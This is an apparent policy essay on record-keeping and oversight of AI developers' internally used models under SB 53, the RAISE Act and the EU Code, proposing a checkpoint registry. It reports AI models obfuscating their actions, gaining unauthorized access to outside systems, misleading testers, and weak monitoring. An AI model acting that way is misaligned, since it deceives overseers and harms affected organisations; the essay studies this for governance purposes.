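Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026. Anthropic's statement that staff had used the model widely late in its development does not give a start date for that use. The company's previous risk report, from February, does not cover this period of internal use. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less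 capable models. Anthropic may well have assessed Mythos Preview before staff began to use it widely, but the February report gave the public no assessment of it.

The starting date affects when California should have received a summary under SB 53's default three-month schedule. If Anthropic assessed the risks of internal use of Mythos Preview in February, a summary could have reached Cal OES by the end of March, before the public announcement. If it made its first assessment in April, it could have waited until the end of June to send the summary. Both timetables seem to comply. The transparency report was due separately by the time Anthropic first gave the model to outside customers.

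Anthropic's April documents contain more about the period of internal use than SB 53 requires. The system card covers a staff survey, how the model changed the analysis in the February risk report, and where the model fell short of the company's research scientists and engineers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from using the model. In a separate risk report, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and disclosed that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obfuscated what they were doing.

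The disclosure about earlier versions is useful because a report on the finished model could easily have left it out. But the phrase "previous versions" doesn't make clear how many checkpoints were involved or whether staff were already using them for work. An investigator would have to use Anthropic's own files to match the episodes to particular checkpoints.

The productivity figure needs more caution. In its review of the February report, METR cited its own research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. People who like a tool may overestimate how much time it saves them. METR also objected that the February argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A fourfold gain, if real, would be an example of this, so logs of what the model did would be useful alongside opinions about how much it helped.

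METR wrote one review of the February report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reader who wants to know what a company claimed on a given day needs the earlier versions of its report as well as the current one.

### A model that only staff use

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report describing two unreleased models, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely, even internally. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

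*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, lists the models' scores on a test of how far they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. But Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capabilities, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a summary that reported only the general index would have made Model 2 look like a minor update, even though it was 12.5 percentage points better than Mythos 5 at the work Anthropic was using it for.

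Anthropic did not have to publish a transparency report for Model 2, but its framework had to cover the model, since "heavy" use surely counts as "extensive" use under SB 53. The August report assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, so Anthropic should have sent Cal OES a summary of that assessment by its next due date. The summary could have been much shorter than the public report, which Mowshowitz says is 186 pages long. If it was, California's officials would have learned more about Model 2 from Anthropic's website than from the confidential filing.

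The company told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models and another on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2. This is a reasonable way to write a risk report, because readers would gain little from a separate chapter on every experiment, but it means that Anthropic chose Mythos 5 and Model 2 from a larger set of models.

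The reports also appear some time after the events they describe. The August report covers models as of 15 July, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. If the next report comes six months after the last, the public might not read about a model that staff began using on 16 July until mid-February, seven months later, unless another part of Anthropic's policy requires an earlier report. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

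Anthropic redacted parts of the August report, and SB 53 may not require it to keep the redacted material. If Anthropic published the report only to follow its voluntary policy, and not to comply with SB 53, it could redact a test result and later delete it.

### What METR saw behind the reports

METR compared the public claims with some of the evidence behind them. Its first review of the August report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), appeared on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after some minor edits.

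Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

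They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. Details of how monitoring fails could help an attacker or a misaligned model, so withholding them doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But officials who receive only a summary are in a similar position to the public, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to ask for the examples.

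From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff far more access than before, letting them use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they also received company hardware and a place to work. Embedded evaluators can look for a model the company forgot to mention, which a reviewer with only a finished report cannot do.

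On 5 November METR published two documents based on greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is high, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. A regulator would still want to know about this kind of disagreement, which would be hard to raise without the private data.

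The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how little of that evidence outsiders can check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

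Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But withholding them also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so other researchers would need to see the evidence to judge whether an evaluator weighed it well.

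Access to all the evidence might not settle the question either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. The evidence is still worth keeping because better methods could make sense of it later. SB 53's five-year rule would not require Anthropic to keep it in this case, because METR, not Anthropic, published these documents.

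### Records that Anthropic had kept anyway

An investigation into Anthropic's cybersecurity tests shows why old test records are worth keeping. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

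Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training environments and of tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, as SB 53 allows, those from January would have been gone by August, and the company would not have known there was a fourth incident to report to the organisation affected. The episode also modestly supports the case for outside examiners, because staff found the missing transcripts as a result of preparing files for METR.

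Generalizing from this requires care. Anthropic chose what to search and used its own model to do most of the reading. Keeping hundreds of millions of transcripts is also expensive and creates a large target for thieves, so other companies may reasonably keep less.

### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

These voluntary practices matter legally if a company has promised them in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted before SB 53, provides for the periodic risk reports, but the company also has a "frontier compliance framework". Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary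 for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

If Calvin's description is accurate, a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of its separate SB 53 framework. If Anthropic skipped a risk report that the policy called for, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty for failure to follow the framework only if the framework included the same commitment. A framework without any binding provisions on internal use might also fall short of the Act. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires it to describe its approach, and that a flexible approach meets that requirement.

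Flexibility has advantages when models change every few weeks. A promise to run a particular test can outlast the test's usefulness, and a company should not have to break its framework to adopt a better test. It could avoid this problem and still make some commitments. For example, it could promise to assess every model before wide internal use and keep the results for five years, while leaving the choice of test open.

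OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases, but the company's practice seems to have become stricter, judging by the blocking evaluation it described in September. Jain also said, when explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release, Ray reported. Until the framework makes the same commitment, OpenAI could drop the internal evaluation without clearly breaking SB 53.

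The frameworks also affect how often a company reports new assessments to California. If Anthropic assessed internal use only in its risk reports, and published those in August and February, it might have nothing new to summarize in November. But the August report also describes a review before internal deployment. If that review assesses catastrophic risk, each new internal model could lead to another assessment, and the November summary should cover any that Anthropic had made since August. Only Anthropic and the few officials with access can tell whether there were any.

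## How close the required records come to a checkpoint registry

Take an invented developer, larger than the company in the earlier examples, that falls under all three regimes in 2027. It has revenue above $500 million, does some of its work in New York, sells in the EU and has signed the Code. It trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and saves 200 checkpoints at even intervals, so each one adds:

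(4 × 10^26) ÷ 200 = 2 × 10^24 operations.

The developer turns the last checkpoint into six versions for its staff. It also distils a smaller model, the monitor, training it partly on the outputs of a version called the reasoner.

| Model | What staff use it for | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Office work | Released in June |
| Unrestricted copy, with few safeguards | Safety testing | Stays internal |
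| Coder | Writing code for products | Stays internal |
| Research agent | Starting and adjusting training runs | Stays internal, with more fine-tuning every night |
| Grader | Scoring other models' answers during training | Stays internal |
| Reasoner | Producing training data in April | Shelved in May because it misled its testers |
| Monitor (3 × 10^25 operations) | Checking the research agent's logs for signs of trouble | Stays internal |

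A checkpoint registry for this one training run would have 207 entries: the 200 checkpoints, the six versions and the monitor.

### Which entries leave a required record

The 50th checkpoint is at exactly 10^26 operations, and both states define a frontier model as one above that figure, so the 51st, at 1.02 × 10^26, is the first to qualify. In total, 150 of the 200 checkpoints and all six versions are above the threshold. The monitor is probably below the states' threshold, but it is at three times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

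A checkpoint can also cross the threshold later, through further training. If the developer went back to the 45th checkpoint, at 9 × 10^25 operations, and applied another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the result would total 1.05 × 10^26 and count as a frontier model. The developer has to know where each model came from and how much computing went into every step to tell which models the state laws cover, but neither state requires it to record this information.

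| Entry | California and New York | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1–50 | None | Results of lighter evaluations, for the few checkpoints tested |
| Checkpoints 51–200 | None for any single checkpoint | The same |
| Assistant | Transparency report | Model Report and ten years of documentation |
| Unrestricted copy, coder, research agent, grader | Internal-use summary, if the developer assessed catastrophic risk from their use | Descriptions in the Model Report, possibly as a group |
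| Reasoner | Internal-use summary, on the same condition | Its past uses and relevant test results, but perhaps not the version itself |
| Monitor | Probably none | Unclear, because the Code does not mention distillation |

In California and New York, the assistant is the only one of the 207 entries certain to have a document. An internal-use summary could cover the other five versions in one paragraph without naming any. The summary may describe the monitor as a safeguard for the research agent, but the developer would not have to report whether the monitor works.

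The Code produces more records. If the developer schedules a lighter evaluation every 5 × 10^25 operations, it will test every 25th checkpoint, or eight in total. The other 192 will have no results, but this matters little for checkpoints that are never run again.

The Code may not require the developer to describe the reasoner, because staff no longer use this version by the time the developer writes its Model Report in June. But the reasoner and the assistant come from the same final checkpoint, and a finding that one of them misled its testers seems relevant to the risks of the other. The developer should therefore report the result. However, the developer itself judges whether the result is relevant, and officials who had never heard of the reasoner would not know to question that judgement.

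### The eight fields compared

The next table compares the registry's eight fields with each regime's requirements. "Required" means developers must record the field's main content for the versions the rule covers. "Partly required" means they must record only some of that content, or must do so for only some versions. "Obtainable on request" means officials can ask for the information, but the developer has no duty to record it beforehand.

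| Field | California | New York | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Partly required for released models: § 22757.12(c) | Partly required for released models: § 1421(3) | Partly required, but versions can be grouped: Measure 7.1 |
| Lineage | Absent | Absent | Partly required, as an account of how the developer made the model: Measure 7.1 |
| Training compute | Absent | Absent | Partly required, as one estimate for the run: Article 52(1) |
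| Location of the weights | Absent; § 22757.12(a)(7) covers only security practices | Absent; § 1421(1)(g) covers only security practices | Partly required, as a list of places: Appendix 4.2 |
| Access | Absent, as for location | Absent, as for location | Partly required, for access to unreleased weights: Appendix 4 |
| Test results | Partly required, as summaries: § 22757.12(c)(2) and (d) | Partly required, as summaries: §§ 1421(3)(b) and 1422(2) | Required: Measures 7.3 and 10.1 |
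| Uses | Partly required, as intended uses of released models: § 22757.12(c)(1) | Partly required, as intended uses of released models: § 1421(3)(a) | Partly required, for the model as a whole: Measure 7.1 |
| Deletion | Absent | Absent | Obtainable on request: Article 91 |

California and New York each partly cover three of the eight fields and leave out the other five. The EU covers seven at least in part, but only test results are rated as fully covered. Even that rating is slightly generous, because the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for all relevant results and a comparison of scores across versions, but not for the name of the checkpoint behind each score.

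Officials could also use Article 91 to fill in the other EU fields, provided they need the information to assess compliance. Information about deletion meets that condition because a signatory must protect a model's weights until it securely deletes them.

New York's law has nothing similar. A large developer must name a main contact and two backups to receive officials' inquiries, but the law, as published by the New York State Senate, doesn't require the developer to answer. The state's office could add some of the missing fields by rule. In either state, the attorney general could use a subpoena to obtain whatever records the developer happened to keep.

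The missing compute field also makes the state laws hard to apply. The copy of SB 53 on AGORA lists "external verifiability" among the factors that California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the definition of a frontier model. The aim is a definition that people outside the company can check, but they can't check a training compute threshold if the developer kept no compute figures.

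### What falls outside the records

A late checkpoint could be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. The 180th was saved after 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so a thief with enough chips could complete the run with another 4 × 10^25, a tenth of the total. It also hasn't had any of the fine-tuning that teaches the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. State law requires the developer to describe how it protects such files but doesn't require it to know how many it has.

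**Lineage.** A record of which models' weights were derived from which would not connect the reasoner with the monitor, because the monitor learned from the reasoner's outputs and may share none of its weights. The connection could still matter, because Charnock and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning" which found that language models can transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they generate. If the monitor picked up the reasoner's tendency to mislead testers, the developer would be relying on a flawed model to watch its research agent. The Model Report should disclose that staff used the model to produce training data, but it need not identify which version produced the data or which model learned from it.

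**Access.** Someone who can edit the research agent's standing instructions can redirect it without changing the weights. Kwon and Casper note that employees with the right permissions may do this deliberately or by writing a poor prompt. They also describe arrangements in which one AI system decides which others to call, with little human oversight. The Code's list of authorised people and software covers access to unreleased weights. It does not clearly cover everyone who can change a version's instructions or every model that can give that version a task.

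**Deletion.** After the developer shelves the reasoner, its weights may still be on two storage clusters and in a backup, and a team that needs a strong model could start using them again in September. Without a deletion entry, an outsider who read that the developer had "retired" the reasoner could not tell whether this was possible.

**The weights themselves.** An entry in a registry records that a model existed, but nobody can rerun a test on an entry. None of the three regimes requires a developer to keep old weights. Storage costs are not the main obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping the 200 checkpoints and six versions for five years would cost:

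206 × 2 × $20 × 60 = $494,400.

Files saved for restarting a run also contain other data and can be several times larger. Theft is a bigger concern than the storage bill, since every old file needs protection for as long as it exists. A narrower rule could cover only the six versions and the eight tested checkpoints. Those 14 files would cost $560 a month to store and give thieves far fewer targets, although the research agent would still produce a new copy every night.

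### Testing Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper attribute the weak oversight of internal models to three gaps: rules with unclear scope, assessments at fixed points in time, and regulators' lack of information. They trace all three to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the risks begin when it reaches the market.

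In the EU, the scope gap is narrower here than in many of the cases they have in mind, because the developer sells the assistant there and, on the Commission's broad view of a model, the Act also covers the other five versions. If the developer had shelved the whole run, it would owe no Model Report and the gap would be wider. The gap remains wide in California and New York, because the monitor probably falls below the computing threshold and a research agent with a dozen users may not be in "extensive" internal use.

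Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does. A rule could apply if the company relies on the model for consequential work, or if the model can reach sensitive infrastructure or has reduced safeguards. This would cover the monitor, the research agent and the unrestricted copy, whatever their training compute, but not the idle checkpoints. However, officials would depend on the developer to report those facts. Kwon and Casper also discuss a threshold for the total computing used to run a model, which would be easier to verify. But it could miss a research agent with twelve users and cover a model that drafts emails for five thousand people. They concede that such thresholds may not track risk directly.

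The research agent illustrates the problem with fixed assessments. Suppose each night's fine-tuning takes 10^22 operations and the agent's score on a test of research skill rises by one percentage point a week. The developer considers a five-point gain material. It will never find a material change if it compares each week's score with the previous week's, but it will find one in the fifth week if it compares each score with that of the version it assessed in January. By the twelfth week, the agent's score will be 12 points higher. Training compute is almost no help in detecting the change, because 90 nights add only 9 × 10^23 operations, about 0.2% of the original run.

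Kwon and Casper warn that a signatory could also treat each small change as immaterial under the Code. The Code's wording leaves less room for this than they suggest. A signatory must update its Model Report when something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. That justification describes the model as it was on a particular date, so the current model should be compared with the model on that date, not with last week's version. The signatory must also state in advance the conditions under which the justification would fail, and it could hardly ignore a score it had named as one of those conditions. However, the signatory would have to run the test again to get that score. An evaluation scheduled every 5 × 10^25 operations would not happen during those 90 nights, so the developer would also need one scheduled by date.

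The information gap differs most between the EU and the US states. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need facts about a model to establish that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until they have done so. In the EU, the notification partly solves this problem. The AI Office would learn of a run of about 4.0 × 10^26 operations near its start and could ask what the developer had made from it. California's officials might receive only a summary that refers to "our internal models", and SB 53 gives them no power to follow it up.

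To address the second gap, Kwon and Casper propose that companies keep continuous, auditable logs of modifications, evaluations and incidents, possibly with periodic inspections. For the research agent, such a log would amount to a registry entry updated every night. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that more intensive oversight is more burdensome, and that regulators would need people able to interpret the logs. They also suggest stronger sanctions, such as restricting a company's releases until its internal models comply, or making executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting those models. Both sanctions would depend on officials being able to detect violations.

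### What Charnock and colleagues would have companies disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers about their internally deployed models, in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Seven of the questions would supply something for a registry:

| Field | What the developer would disclose | How far it fills the field |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | Not at all |
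| Lineage | Whether internal models are fine-tuned, distilled or otherwise related to public ones | Partly |
| Training compute | Nothing; one question covers the share of computing spent on running internal models | Not at all |
| Location of the weights | Nothing | Not at all |
| Access | Roughly how many employees have access, their seniority and any tiers of access | Partly |
| Test results | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, and scores on misalignment tests | Mostly, if given for each model |
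| Uses | Kinds of task, and how long models work without human steering | Mostly, if given for each model |
| Deletion | Nothing | Not at all |

Compared with current state requirements, a checkpoint registry would add the most information about a model's lineage, who has access to it and how it is used internally. To answer the lineage question fully, a developer would have to disclose that it had distilled the monitor, a fact that state law probably lets it omit.

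Even a perfect registry would be a poor substitute for Charnock and colleagues' list of questions. Except for the one about computing, the remaining questions concern how a company supervises its models: what safeguards it uses, how it has tried to defeat them, which uses it prohibits and how it responds to worrying behaviour. A registry would show that the research agent can start training runs, but not whether an expert reviews the agent's changes, which Charnock and colleagues would ask.

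For companies that cannot answer everything, they recommend starting with four disclosures:

- the behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them;
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the item on capabilities bears on a registry field. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has been running, but gave those questions lower priority. This is sensible for judging risk, since a company with forty harmless versions may be safer than one with a single dangerous version. But a count helps officials check whether a report is complete, because an official who knows that the developer has six versions in use will notice if the report covers only five.

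They favour a separate periodic report over a section in a system card, partly because a report tied to a release could leave out models that did not contribute to that release. The company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They also discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to base each report's level of detail on how much the risk has grown since the last one. The grader might then get one line in most quarters and the research agent several pages.

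### The case for a mandatory registry

A registry would help most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a supplier tells the developer on 3 September that an AI agent broke into its servers on 20 August. The research agent has changed 14 times since then. Investigators need the weights, instructions and permissions it had on 20 August, and a list of the training runs it started before anyone noticed. They also need to know whether the monitor was checking the agent's logs that night, and which version of the monitor was in use. The Code requires the developer to analyse the cause and identify "the model involved", but that phrase could mean all six versions. A registry would give investigators a dated entry to start from, whereas without one engineers would have to piece the history together from whatever logs had survived.

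Outsiders could also use a registry to check a company's claims. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider could test its reports. They note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies. An evaluator with this access still has to trust the company about which model is the most capable. A complete list of models with test results would let the evaluator choose which one to assess.

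### The case against

The obvious objection to a registry is the staff time it would take. The training software already has the time, run and cluster for each of the 200 saved checkpoints, so it could write those entries automatically. Staff would have to keep the entries for the seven working models current. If each model takes an hour a week, the total is seven hours. At that rate, a company with 300 versions would need 300 hours a week, or between seven and eight full-time employees, and some of those would be engineers it would rather have working on safety.

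The choice of threshold could multiply this burden. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that the European Commission published with the chapter, they warned that the EU threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A registry duty with that threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier.

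Theft is a more serious concern. A thief could learn from the complete registry which cluster held the unrestricted copy and whose account could open it. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping locations and access lists in a separate, better-protected system, and officials would rarely need the exact addresses. But investigators would need a way to connect the two systems, so some trusted employees would have to have access to both.

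Companies would also object that entries reveal trade secrets. The lineage field, for example, could show how the developer makes small models so cheaply. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle sensitive commercial information, though this takes secure facilities and expert staff. The objection is weaker if the registry stays inside the company, but the registry is then less effective because officials have to find a reason to ask for it.

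Because the list changes every night, a copy of the research agent's entry sent to officials on 31 March would be out of date by 1 April. This is a strong argument against quarterly copies for day-to-day supervision. If the developer adds new lines instead of overwriting old ones, it matters much less for an investigation, which needs the entry as it stood on a past date.

There may not be enough officials to read such records either. The Code's drafting chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. A registry can be useful even if nobody reads it until an incident, but errors and omissions are easier to hide in records that nobody reads.

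The hardest objection to answer is that companies would adapt to the rule. If every new version needed an entry, a developer could avoid a second entry by calling the coder and the research agent one version with two settings. Lawmakers would have to define a new version, perhaps as any change to the weights, tools, permissions or safeguards, but under that definition the research agent would need a new entry every night. Exempting small changes would reduce the paperwork, but small changes could again add up to a large one without a new entry. The best compromise is probably to give the agent one entry, log its nightly changes automatically, and require a full new entry when the total change since the last assessment passes a set limit.

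These objections are much stronger against publishing a registry, or sending copies to the government, than against requiring the company to keep one. A modest duty could require full entries for models that staff use or test, and one automatic line for everything else. Every three months, the company could send officials a hash of the registry, which would let them check later whether the company had changed earlier entries without revealing the contents. The hash would not expose a version that the company had left out from the start, so an auditor would still have to compare the registry with storage and training logs.

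From January 2028, New York's office must produce an annual report with any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act, and these could include such a duty.

### Whether a developer needs a registry anyway

Much of the argument about cost depends on what a developer must already do. California and New York both ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Suppose a developer tells California, "We assessed every model that can start training runs." To know this is true, the developer needs a list of those models and the dates of their assessments. If it had no list and forgot a version, it might have acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that claiming to have assessed "every" model was reasonable.

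The developer could avoid the problem by claiming less. To say "We assessed our research agent in January," it needs to know about only one model and one date. The statement is truthful even if three other versions with the same permissions have never been tested, although officials could argue that it is misleading by omission. Under state law, a developer therefore needs an inventory to make broad claims, and has a reason to make narrow claims if it lacks one.

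A signatory to the Code has less choice, because it must describe the versions it uses, compare test scores across them, control access to unreleased weights and identify the model involved in a serious incident. Doing all this reliably would be hard without most of the information in a registry, at least for versions in use.

But that information may be spread across several systems. The training system may identify the research agent by a run number, the storage system by a file path, and the testers by a nickname. The records could all be accurate and still be useless to someone who can't match them. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their own proposal to come at the start, from "constructing and reconciling an inventory" and setting up a reporting process, and later reports to cost comparatively little.

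If they are right, a legal duty would add less work for a careful developer than one might expect from the 207 entries. It would mainly change how long the developer has to keep the information. Now, the developer could match up its records for the March summary, send the summary to California and delete the inventory in April.
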